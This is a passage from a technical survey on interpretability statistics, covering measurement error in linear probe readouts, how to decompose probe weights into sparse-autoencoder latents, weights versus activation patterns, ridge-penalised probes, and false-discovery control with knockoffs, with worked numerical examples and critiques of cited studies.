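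Rerunning a statement doesn't change the readout, so researchers who want repeated measurements have to change something else. They can, for example, train several probes on separate sets of labelled statements and compare their readouts on new statements. The differences show how much a readout depends on the training examples, but they don't show mistakes that all the probes make. If every training set contains only statements with equally familiar names, every probe will learn the same mixture of truth and familiarity. The probes will then agree almost perfectly, and the estimated error variance will be close to zero.

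Another option is to paraphrase the inputs, for example by comparing the readouts for "Paris is in France" and "France contains Paris". This reveals errors that depend on wording. But both sentences contain the same familiar names, so the comparison again misses any error due to familiarity. Paraphrasing can also make the error look larger than it is, because a paraphrase may differ in tone, and a probe for tone should respond to that difference.

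Suppose that half of the error variance in the two-variable example is common to all the probes and the other half is specific to each one. Comparing probes then gives an estimated error variance of 0.5 instead of 1. Subtracting this estimate gives coefficients of 0.42 and 0.47, so a researcher who followed the procedure correctly would still report the wrong feature. Averaging the readouts of many probes doesn't help either, because it removes only the error specific to each probe.

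Trusted labels can reveal shared errors. If a researcher carefully labels a few hundred statements as true or false and puts the readout on the same scale as the labels, the differences between them include every kind of error. These differences also show whether the errors are classical. Suppose the truth readout is *x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, where *x*₁ is truth and *x*₂ is familiarity, and the outcome depends only on *x*₁, with a coefficient of 1. Regressing the outcome on the readout and *x*₂ gives coefficients of 1 and −0.5, and subtracting any amount from the readout's variance can't correct them. But on the trusted set, the researcher would see that the errors correlate with familiarity.

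The main drawback of a trusted set is that it is small. With 200 examples and normal errors, an estimate of the error variance has a standard error of about 10%. If the true variance is 1, estimates of 0.9 and 1.1 leave the irrelevant feature with coefficients of 0.17 and −0.31, respectively. The approach is also practical only for a handful of probes. Three readouts have six error variances and covariances to estimate, but an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million. There are also no trusted labels for how active a latent should have been.

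### A second measurement as an instrument

If two probes for truth have unrelated errors, we can remove the bias without estimating the error variance. We first regress the readout of one probe on the readout of the other and on *x*₂. We then use the predicted values from this regression in place of the first readout. The predicted values can't contain the first probe's errors, because neither predictor is related to them. In the two-variable example, this gives the correct coefficients of 1 and 0. Economists call the second readout an instrumental variable. Like repeated measurement, this method doesn't correct for errors that the probes share. If the two probes share half of their error variance, the coefficients are again 0.42 and 0.47.

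Bahadori and Heckerman (2021), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, use a two-stage regression of this kind to explain a classifier's predictions through named concepts. They use the class label as the instrument, predicting each concept annotation from it and then basing the explanation on the predicted values. This averages out noise and confounding unrelated to the class, and they report better concept rankings on synthetic and real data. The method can't remove an error that affects a whole class, such as ChatGPT's species-wide mistakes in the study by Park and colleagues.

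### Calibrating the readouts

A readout is calibrated if it is right on average at every level. For example, 70% of the statements with a truth readout of 0.7 should be true. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) calibrated probes in this sense on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They were studying what they call a conceptual belief space, in which a model's judgements about related concepts, such as emotions, move along a simple geometric surface as the model reads a story.

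In one study, researchers asked a model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening a story was so far, after each sentence, and rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1. They then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the model's activations as it read the story without the question. The raw predictions were systematically off, but isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases, largely corrected this. On 500 new stories, the typical error for emotions was 0.09.

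This calibration used the model's own ratings as its target. A calibrated happiness readout therefore estimates the rating the model would give the story, which may differ from how happy the story is. That target is right for studying the model's beliefs, but a researcher whose regression treats the readout as a measure of the concept itself would need to calibrate against trusted ratings.

Even perfect calibration of each readout doesn't solve the selection problem. In the two-variable example, calibrating *z*₁ means multiplying it by its reliability of ½. Its regression coefficient then doubles from 0.26 to 0.53, while the irrelevant feature's coefficient stays at 0.59. If the software rescales the features to variance one, this calibration changes nothing. Isotonic calibration can also transform the scale nonlinearly, but it uses only one readout, so it can't supply the information about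 *x*₁ that *x*₂ contains.

Predicting the true concept from all the readouts together does help. With normally distributed variables, the best prediction of *x*₁ from both recorded features is 0.26*z*₁ + 0.59*x*₂. If we replace *z*₁ with this prediction in the regression, we get a coefficient of 1 on the prediction and 0 on *x*₂. This is because the prediction already includes all the information *x*₂ contains about *x*₁, and its remaining error is uncorrelated with both features.

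This method, which statisticians call regression calibration, needs true values of *x*₁ for some examples to learn the prediction formula, and the formula must also hold for the rest of the data. This is a strong assumption for truth probes, because Marks and Tegmark found that the relation between truth and probable text reversed when they added "not" to their statements. The outcome must also depend on the readouts only through the true concepts, so an error that itself affects the outcome would still bias the result. Finally, the corrected estimate is less precise, because when *x*₂ is held fixed, the predicted feature has a variance of only 0.10, compared with 0.36 for *x*₁ itself, leaving less variation to distinguish the two features.

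### Carrying the uncertainty into the explanation

Some methods for explaining image classifiers treat concept scores as uncertain and try to keep the uncertain ones from dominating. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) proposes one called U-ACE. The user supplies a list of concepts as text and a set of unlabelled images. CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space, then scores how well each image matches each concept.

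U-ACE next looks for a direction in the classifier's last layer that reproduces CLIP's scores for a concept. If the match is good, the classifier probably encodes the concept and the error estimate is small. If the match is poor, U-ACE shrinks the concept's score and widens its error interval. It then fits a Bayesian linear regression of the classifier's output on the scores. The prior pulls every weight toward zero, more strongly for concepts with larger errors. The weights shrink but don't become exactly zero, so the result is a ranking of concepts rather than a support. Piratla and colleagues rank each concept by the mean of its weight divided by the weight's standard deviation.

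This assumption penalizes each squared weight in proportion to the concept's squared error. Measurement error already creates a similar penalty, which Loh and Wainwright subtract and U-ACE adds to. In the two-variable example, adding a second penalty of the same size lowers the coefficient of the true cause from 0.26 to 0.15 and raises that of the irrelevant feature from 0.59 to 0.68. U-ACE can therefore make an explanation more stable, but it doesn't correct for measurement error, and a cause that is hard to measure may disappear from the top of the ranking.

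Piratla and colleagues prove U-ACE's advantage in two simple settings. In one, the list of concepts contains a single relevant concept, measured almost exactly, and many irrelevant ones with noisy scores. As the list grows, the probability that ordinary regression ranks the relevant concept first falls exponentially, while U-ACE gives that concept a weight of about 1 and the others about 0. This setting is the opposite of the two-variable example, where the relevant feature is the noisy one.

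In the other setting, the list contains only two concepts, both nearly irrelevant. Ordinary regression can still reproduce the output by using the small difference between them. For example, if the concepts overlap with the relevant direction by 0.02 and 0.01, regression gives them weights of 99 and −98. U-ACE gives both a weight near zero.

They also tested U-ACE on a scene classifier, using 730 candidate concepts and 50 types of scene. For comparison, they ran a lasso on human annotations of the same concepts. Each concept's score was its importance rank divided by the number of concepts. For the top 20 concepts in this reference, U-ACE's scores differed from the reference scores by 0.09 on average with one image collection and 0.11 with another. Three earlier methods differed by 0.13 to 0.19 with the first collection and 0.18 to 0.41 with the second. Switching collections changed U-ACE's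 scores by 0.19 and the earlier methods' scores by at least 0.32. But it also changed the reference scores by 0.41, so the reference is not a very reliable standard.

In a final test, Piratla and colleagues looked for known spurious cues in an object classifier, such as its use of doors to recognise doormats. Out of 2,020 candidate words, U-ACE ranked the known cue in its top ten for 25 of 40 classes and in its top 50 for 36. For the better of two earlier methods, the figures were 22 and 31. They acknowledge that this test measures only how many known cues a method finds, not how many of its other top concepts are wrong.

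*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) uses uncertain concept scores to decide when a classifier should return several classes, or none, instead of one. The model learns a short list of expected concepts for each class and adds up the mismatches between that list and an image's concept scores. It returns every class whose total is below a cut-off. The cut-off is chosen on a separate calibration set so that the returned set contains the right class with a chosen probability, such as 90%, provided that new images resemble the calibration images. This guarantee covers the predicted class but not the list of concepts. The model learns its lists from the predicted scores, so if the concept detector consistently mistakes one concept for another, the wrong concept can end up on the list while the 90% guarantee still holds.

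## What do a probe's weights say about the features it reads?

A trained probe's weights are known exactly, but the direction they define may not match any single feature. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a network with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". A linear probe along the sum of the two can look like evidence of a dedicated "red triangle" feature.

### Splitting a readout into latents

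An SAE has an encoder, which computes the latents' activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds the network's activation from them. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, the encoder computes latent *i* as

*f*ᵢ = *σ*(*v*ᵢ·*h* + *c*ᵢ)

where *v*ᵢ is a learned vector, *c*ᵢ is a learned constant, and *σ* sets low values to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent by its direction, sums the results and adds a constant vector *g*. As in the first section, taking the dot product with the probe's weights splits the readout into one term per latent and a remainder from the SAE's error *e*, here with the constants written out:

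*r* = (*b* + *w*·*g*) + *f*₁(*w*·*d*₁) + *f*₂(*w*·*d*₂) + … + *w*·*e*

This equation is exact even if the SAE is poor, because a poor SAE moves more of the readout into the last term, *w*·*e*. Researchers should therefore check how much this term varies before they interpret the other terms.

The alignment of latent *i* with the probe is *w*·*d*ᵢ, and its contribution to a particular readout is *f*ᵢ(*w*·*d*ᵢ). Alignment and contribution can rank latents very differently, as in this invented example with three latents.

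| Latent | Alignment | Statements on which it is active | Activation when active | Average contribution | Standard deviation of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1% | 2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 50% | 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | −0.2 | 100% | 5 | −1.00 | 0 |

Latent A is by far the best aligned, but its average contribution is only about a thirtieth of B's. Latent C has the largest average contribution in absolute terms, but it subtracts the same amount from every readout, so it doesn't make one statement score higher than another. Those differences depend more on the spread of a latent's contributions than on their average. If A and B are independent and the SAE makes no errors, B accounts for 92% of the variance in the readouts and A for 8%.

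Alignment is still useful because it measures how strongly the probe would respond to one unit of a latent, while contribution also depends on which texts the researcher used. On the rare statements where A is active, A adds 1.8 to the readout, more than B ever does. On a dataset full of such statements, A would rank first by both alignment and contribution.

Neither ranking shows which latents separate true statements from false ones, because that also depends on how much each latent's average activation differs between the two. If latent B has the same average activation on both, it adds nothing to the difference between their average readouts, even though it causes most of the variation in the readout.

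A latent also can't contribute to a readout if it is inactive at the token the probe reads. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines cases where setting a latent to zero had a non-negligible estimated effect on the model but little or no implied effect on a probe's readout. In 15 of 17 such cases on GPT-2 and 197 of 199 on two Gemma models, the latent was never active at the final token, the only one the probe read. A latent can also affect the readout but have little effect on the model, so Tiwari and colleagues used ablation to test whether the latents best aligned with their truth probe also drive the model's answers.

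### Why not put the weights through the encoder?

Feeding *w* to the SAE's encoder as if it were an activation and reading off the active latents is misleading. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) explains why for steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The paper's steering vectors were average differences between activations on two sets of prompts, which is also how Marks and Tegmark built their simpler truth probe. Mayne and colleagues didn't study probes, but their two objections also apply to probe weights.

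Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or modify it. They built it from pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B, in which one prompt ended with the corrigible answer and the other with the alternative. They then passed this vector and a vector of zeros separately through an SAE with 16,384 latents. Four of the five most active latents were the same for both, with similar activations.

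| Latent | Activation for the corrigibility vector | Activation for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

A zero vector contains no features, so its list depends only on the encoder's constants. The corrigibility vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so those constants mostly determine its list too. Vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, had the same two latents at the top of their lists.

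Making the vector longer doesn't help. Normal activations contain components that are present whatever the text, and the encoder's constants cancel them. Latent 4888 has a large positive constant because ordinary activations are strongly negative along its direction. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the shared component, so the constant has nothing left to cancel. By the figures in the table, the corrigibility vector itself adds only about 6 to latent 4888, so making the vector ten times longer would raise the latent's activation to about 149 instead of bringing it down to zero.

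The other objection is that a difference between two activations can contain a negative amount of a latent, but the encoder can only return zero or a positive number. Among the latents active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts with the non-corrigible answer. For each of the seven behaviours, Mayne and colleagues also took the 100 latents whose average activations differed most between the two kinds of prompt, and found that 44 to 58 of them had a negative difference.

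The encoder can replace a negative amount of one latent with a positive amount of another. Latent 14004 was active mainly on the non-corrigible prompts, so the steering vector should contain a negative amount of it, but the encoder returned zero for it and instead activated latent 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt. The directions of the two latents have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so moving away from one means moving towards the other.

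Reversing the sign of every weight in a truth probe turns it into a falsehood probe and reverses the sign of its alignment with each feature, but the encoder's output does not change sign in this way.

Sparse approximation keeps the dictionary but drops the encoder. It looks for a few coefficients *a*ᵢ that minimise the squared length of

*w* − *a*₁*d*₁ − *a*₂*d*₂ − …

A simple version picks the direction that best matches *w*, subtracts the best multiple of it, and repeats on the remainder. Mayne and colleagues mention gradient pursuit, a more refined algorithm that other researchers had applied to steering vectors. These methods have no encoder constants, so they assign no latents to a zero vector. But the ambiguity between opposed latents remains. If a vector is exactly minus the direction of latent 14004, a method that allows negative coefficients returns −1 times that latent, while one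 that allows only nonnegative coefficients returns 0.82 times latent 3517, which reproduces 67% of the vector's squared length. Mayne and colleagues suggest that both descriptions could be right in different contexts, because adding the vector may weaken latent 14004 where it is active and activate latent 3517 elsewhere.

They also propose, but had not yet tested, decomposing the two activations separately and subtracting the results, instead of decomposing the difference. This keeps the SAE's inputs normal and allows negative values, though it includes the SAE's errors from both decompositions. For a probe built from class averages, each latent's coefficient is the difference between its average activations in the two classes.

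A latent's effect on the readout depends on its alignment with *w*, not on its coefficient in the sparse approximation. Suppose *w* equals *d*₁, and *d*₂ has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The sparsest approximation of *w* has a coefficient of 1 for the first latent and 0 for the second, but each unit of the second latent still raises the readout by 0.6. The coefficients describe what a researcher would add to an activation by steering along *w*.

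### Weights that cancel noise

A feature can get a large weight in a probe because it helps remove noise, as familiarity did in the invented truth example. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) described this problem for brain recordings. Researchers trained linear classifiers on many measurement channels and commonly read a large weight as evidence that the channel carried the signal.

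In one of their examples, the first of two channels averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages zero in both. The noise in the channels has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier weights the channels in the ratio 1 to 2, so the channel without signal gets twice the weight. When noise pushes the first channel up, it tends to push the second one down by a smaller amount. Adding twice the second channel therefore cancels much of the noise, reducing its variance from 1.02 to 0.42. With normally distributed noise, the error rate falls from about 7% to about 1%.

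To find out where the signal is, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern. For a single readout, the formula is

*a* = *Cw* / Var(*r*)

where *C* is the covariance matrix of the channels over the whole dataset. Entry *i* of the pattern is the covariance of channel *i* with the readout, divided by the variance of the readout. It measures how much the channel rises, on average, when the readout rises by one. For several readouts at once, the inverse of their covariance matrix replaces the division.

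In the example, the difference between the conditions raises the first channel's variance by 2.25, to 3.27. With weights of 1 and 2, the first channel's covariance with the readout is 3.27 − 2 × 0.30 = 2.67, and the second channel's is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0. The readout's variance is also 2.67, so the pattern is 1 for the first channel and 0 for the second. Weights and patterns point in the same direction if the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, but real recordings hardly ever meet this condition.

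Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels. One component carried the signal and a much stronger one was a distraction. The weights from unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. A penalty on squared weights raised this to 0.76, and the lasso penalty raised it to 0.65. After conversion, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 for every method. Before conversion, every method's weights, including the sparse ones, were large in a corner of the grid with no signal.

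A pattern describes the probe's readout, which may mix the target with other features. The first section's probe, trained on statements with equally familiar names, ended up measuring truth plus familiarity. Its pattern on ordinary statements has an entry of 0.5 for familiarity, although familiarity carries no information about truth. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend judging a pattern together with how well the probe predicts the target.

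For an ordinary least-squares probe, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the label. With two classes, this covariance is proportional to the difference in means, so ranking features by their pattern is the same as ranking them by the simplest selection score. We can therefore use the pattern to support claims about the information in each feature, and the weights to support claims about how the probe reads the features out.

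### Weights and patterns in language models

The gap between weights and patterns is large on real activations. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They recorded activations while a model reasoned step by step and copied each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They trained the probes to predict whether the copied activation would produce the right answer.

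The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen. It was 0.99 between the pattern and the difference in class means. The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median similarity was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the patterns. These probes had a penalty on squared weights, tuned for accuracy on held-out questions, so ordinary regularisation had not eliminated the gap between weights and patterns.

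In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) asked whether the best direction for reading a concept is also the best for changing it. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They started with a direction that classifies well, computed by dividing the difference in means by the variation within each class. They then adjusted a single setting to move this direction gradually toward the plain difference in means.

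The best directions for reading had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The best directions for steering were closer to the difference in means for both concepts and all three models. At the same side effect on unrelated text, the best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. The sentiment results were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and some directions in between steered 27% to 56% better, but that advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for reading and steering.

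### Why unpenalised probes follow quiet directions

Some large weights cancel noise that is really there, but others come from chance correlations along directions in which the activations barely vary. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied regression probes with and without a ridge penalty, which adds *λ* times the sum of squared weights to the sum of squared errors. They describe activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. The regression then splits into a separate problem for each direction. If *z* is an activation's coordinate along one of them, *t* is the target and *n* is the number of examples, the weight on that direction is

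Cov(*z*, *t*) / (Var(*z*) + *λ*/*n*)

Even when the value *z* along a direction is unrelated to the target *t*, the two will have a small covariance in a finite sample. Its typical size is the standard deviation of *z* times that of *t*, divided by √*n*. Without a penalty, the regression divides this covariance by the variance of *z*, so the weight is proportional to 1 over the standard deviation of *z* and grows without limit as that standard deviation approaches zero. With a penalty, the denominator can't fall below *λ*/*n*, so the weight shrinks towards zero instead.

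The table illustrates this for 8,000 examples and a target with variance one. The correlations for the irrelevant directions are typical chance values.

| Direction | Standard deviation | Correlation with target | Weight without a penalty | Weight with *λ* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Irrelevant, loud | 2 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Irrelevant, quiet | 0.01 | 0.011 | 1.1 | 0.0001 |

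Without a penalty, the quiet direction gets over four times the weight of the relevant one, but it typically changes the readout by only about 0.01 because its coordinate hardly varies. The rare latent A also has a large weight and a tiny contribution.

Emneby and colleagues tested the consequences in two networks. The first is a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor must track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The researchers calculated these probabilities exactly and used them as the probe's target. The dataset contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by its probability, so there was no sampling noise. To test a probe, the researchers edited the activation just enough to move the readout to a new set of probabilities and checked whether the network's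 prediction of the next symbol changed to match.

The second network was Llama-2-7B, and the target was the birth year of a named person. The 8,000 prompts had the form "[name] was born in 19", and the probe read the layer 8 activation at the end of the name. To test a direction, the researchers replaced the activation's coordinate along that direction for one person with the value for another person. The model's predicted decade should then move to the second person's birth decade.

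For comparison, they used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which trains a direction to make such interventions work. The table shows mean squared errors for both tasks. Probe loss measures how well the target can be predicted, and intervention loss measures how far the edited network's output is from the correct one.

| Network and direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
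|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, no penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, the unpenalised probe predicted the target best, but editing along its direction had almost no effect. On Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention, which corresponds to a typical error of 3.7 decades. The ridge direction reduced the typical error to 2.7 decades and DAS reduced it to 2.5, so even the best directions gave only partial control.

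The unpenalised weights were concentrated on low-variance directions. In the small transformer, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the squared weight. Variation that small looks more like rounding error than anything the network computes. Seven directions together held over 99.9% of the squared weight, and DAS found no effective direction among their combinations. In Llama, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero.

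Part of this failure follows from how the tests work. When the weights are large, a tiny edit can change the readout, and swapping coordinates along a low-variance direction barely changes the activation. The interventions therefore show that these naturally occurring differences have no meaningful effect on the network, but they don't test much larger edits along the same direction.

The ridge penalty doesn't simply favour the directions that vary most. In Llama, the highest-variance component had about 6,700 times the variance of the best ridge direction, which put little weight on that component. As *λ* grows very large, the weights become proportional to each direction's covariance with the target, so they point the same way as the unpenalised probe's pattern. On Llama, the intervention loss fell at first as *λ* increased and then rose again, so the best direction for interventions was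 between the unpenalised probe's weights and its pattern.

Emneby and colleagues fitted and evaluated the probes in the table on the same data. They also chose the ridge penalty by its intervention loss, so the comparison with the unpenalised probe isn't entirely fair. But they chose from only about a dozen penalties and trained every candidate probe only to predict the target, so it is still informative that one of them came so close to DAS.

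A separate check held out 20% of the data. On Llama, the unpenalised probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on the new data, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Ordinary overfitting with 4,096 weights and 6,400 examples would produce an increase as large as the unpenalised probe's. Held-out testing would therefore have identified the bad probe on Llama, but not in the small transformer, where the unpenalised probe's loss on new sequences was still less than a tenth of the ridge probe's. The quiet directions in the small transformer carried real information about the target that the network didn't seem to use.

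Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by testing interventions, which requires knowing what the network should output after each intervention. Their evidence comes from one language model and one toy network. Their theory covers numerical targets, but most probes are trained on categories with logistic regression. A similar effect may still explain why Tiwari and colleagues' most regularised truth probe shared almost no top features with their unregularised one.

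Large weights on low-variance directions would also distort a list of latents, because any latent that overlaps slightly with a heavily weighted direction gets a large alignment with the probe, whatever concept it represents. Failing to reconstruct low-variance directions also adds little to the squared error that an SAE is trained to minimise. Much of an unpenalised probe's readout could therefore end up in *w*·*e*, the part that comes from the SAE's reconstruction error and that no latent can account for.

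## How can false selections be controlled?

Anyone who searches thousands of latents for a few that matter will also find some that fit by chance. Statisticians have methods for limiting the share of such false selections, and others for checking whether a selection survives small changes to the data. Nearly all of these methods come from general regression, and researchers have tried only a few of them on network activations.

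### Thousands of tests at once

Suppose a researcher tests 32,000 latents for correlation with a label, and none of them is related to it. At the 5% level, about 1,600 latents will still pass the test by chance. The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a latent is selected only if its correlation is at least about 4.8 standard errors from zero. This keeps the chance of even one false selection below 5%, but it also misses many latents whose correlation with the label is real but weak.

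A less strict goal is to limit the false discovery rate (FDR). A study's false discovery proportion is the number of false selections divided by the total number of selections, or zero if nothing is selected. The FDR is the average of this proportion over hypothetical repetitions of the study. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which loosens the significance cut-off as more latents pass. If 100 of the 32,000 latents have overwhelming signals and the target is 10%, the procedure selects those 100 and about 11 others.

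Neither correction removes latents that track something correlated with the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* warns that some latents found by comparing reasoning-style text with ordinary text may respond to simple words or a writing style that often accompanies reasoning. The activations of such latents do differ between the two kinds of text, so these latents pass any correction for multiple testing.

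### How knockoffs work

Barber and Candès introduced a method for regression in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014). They count a selection as false if the feature adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. In the invented truth example, *x*₃ correlates with truth but would be a false selection, because *x*₁ and *x*₂ determine truth exactly.

The researcher first makes a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of every feature without looking at the outcome. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026), which uses knockoffs to choose a network's input variables, gives the conditions on the covariances. The copies must have the same covariances with each other as the originals do, and each copy must have the same covariance with every *other* original as its own original does.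 Only a copy's covariance with its own original may be lower, compared with that original's variance.

How low a copy's correlation with its original can be depends on how correlated the features are with each other. If two features with variance one have a correlation of 0.8, each copy's correlation with its original can be as low as 0.6, provided both are lowered equally. If the features have a correlation of 0.99, it can't go below 0.98. The copies are then almost identical to the originals, so the method can hardly distinguish a real feature from its copy.

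Next, the researcher fits a model, such as the lasso, to all the originals and copies together. If *b*ⱼ is the coefficient of feature *j* and *b̃*ⱼ is the coefficient of its copy, the comparison statistic is

*W*ⱼ = |*b*ⱼ| − |*b̃*ⱼ|

A relevant feature should beat its copy and get a large positive *W*. An irrelevant feature is interchangeable with its copy, so its *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are due to chance. For a cut-off *τ*, the estimated share of false selections is

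(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*τ*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *τ*)

The researcher uses the smallest *τ* that brings this estimate down to the target. With the invented counts below and a target of 10%, *τ* is 0.2 and the method selects 40 features.

| Cut-off *τ* | Features with *W* ≥ *τ* | Features with *W* ≤ −*τ* | Estimated share of false selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 11 | 20% |
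| 0.2 | 40 | 3 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 1 | 8% |

The added 1 is necessary for the guarantee, but it means that with a target of 10%, the method selects either at least ten features or none. If a concept depends on only five latents, the method can't select just those five.

The original guarantee doesn't rely on large-sample approximations or on the size of the coefficients, but it covers only linear regression with at least as many examples as features. A later version, model-X knockoffs, allows any relation between the features and the outcome, but it requires knowing the features' joint distribution exactly. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) shows that when that distribution is estimated, the FDR can exceed its target by an amount proportional to the error in estimating how each feature depends on the others.

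### Knockoffs on SAE latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied model-X knockoffs to SAE latents. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and the activations came from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model. From the SAE's 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, made a knockoff copy of each, and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to all 1,024 variables. At a target FDR of 10%, the method selected the 129 latents with a *W* of at least 0.158. The formula above implies that at most 11 latents had a *W* of −0.158 or lower.

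There are several reasons to doubt Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and the other 75% don't.

The copies depend on a normal approximation, which fits sparse, non-negative latents poorly. In an example from the section on noisy labels, latent *x*₂ equals 1 only when latent *x*₁ is at its maximum of 2, and the label depends on *x*₁ alone. A linear regression still gives *x*₂ a coefficient of −1, while normal copies would get coefficients of zero. The irrelevant latent *x*₂ therefore gets a *W* of 1 and looks like a strong finding. A copy of *x*₂ made without the approximation would also have to equal 1 whenever *x*₁ is 2. It would then be identical to *x*₂, so neither would reliably get the larger coefficient.

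The experiment also used only one random seed. The copies contain random noise, so another seed would produce different copies and probably a somewhat different list.

Enkhbayar reports only one accuracy, 77.4% on the training sentences. The paper attributes it in one place to a classifier on the 129 selected latents and in another to a classifier on all 1,024 latents and copies. The discrepancy matters because a classifier with more columns can fit more noise. With 4,096 random labels, an unpenalised linear classifier on 129 columns of noise would get about 57% of the training labels right, and one on 1,024 columns about 72%. A penalty would lower both figures, but only a test on held-out sentences could show how much of the 77.4% comes from real signal rather than overfitting.

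The FDR is an average over repetitions, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's further suggestion that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 latents are false. A method whose selections are 0% false in half of all studies and 20% false in the other half has an FDR of 10%. A single list of 129 latents could easily contain more than 13 false ones, even if every assumption holds.

The guarantee doesn't cover the rejected latents, since knockoffs can miss real features. Enkhbayar interprets the most negative *W* values as a sign of misleading latents, but chance alone gives negative values to about half of the irrelevant features. The evidence that the selected latents stand out is also weaker than it looks. Their average *W* is 5.4 times the average absolute *W* of the rest, but they were selected using *W*, so some gap is inevitable. Taking the top quarter of pure normal noise would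 give a ratio of about 2.

### When a valid procedure selects the wrong feature

Knockoffs have a more basic problem that perfect copies, many seeds and held-out data wouldn't fix. They test whether a feature adds information given the other *measured* features, which a feature can do without affecting the outcome. In the two-variable example, *x*₁ determines the outcome, but the researcher has only the noisy *z*₁, so the accurately measured bystander *x*₂ gets the larger coefficient. Selecting *x*₂ doesn't count as a false discovery because it adds information that *z*₁ lacks. With enough data, *W* is about 0.59 for *x*₂ and 0.26 for *z*₁.

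The share of selected features that have no effect on the outcome can be far above the target FDR. Suppose the outcome is the sum of 20 independent causes, each measured as badly as *x*₁ and each with its own accurately measured bystander. With enough data, knockoffs select all 40 features. Half of these have no effect on the outcome, but the FDR, as knockoffs define it, is zero.

Leaving a cause out of the candidates has the same effect as measuring it with zero reliability. Enkhbayar's filter removed 32,256 latents before the test. If a removed latent carries information about sentiment that the remaining 512 lack, any of the 512 that correlates with it may count as a genuine discovery.

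In general statistics, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Feature Selection for High-Dimensional Measurement Error Models*, define false selections by the true features instead of the recorded ones. Exact copies of unobserved features can't be made, so their method, DP-knockoff, uses test statistics corrected for the bias from measurement error. They prove that it keeps the FDR within the chosen level as the data grow, if the errors are additive. *Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Error-in-Variables Models via Controlling the False Discovery Proportion* has a similar goal. So does *Calibrated Equilibrium Estimation and Double Selection*, by Luo, Li and colleagues, for partly linear models.

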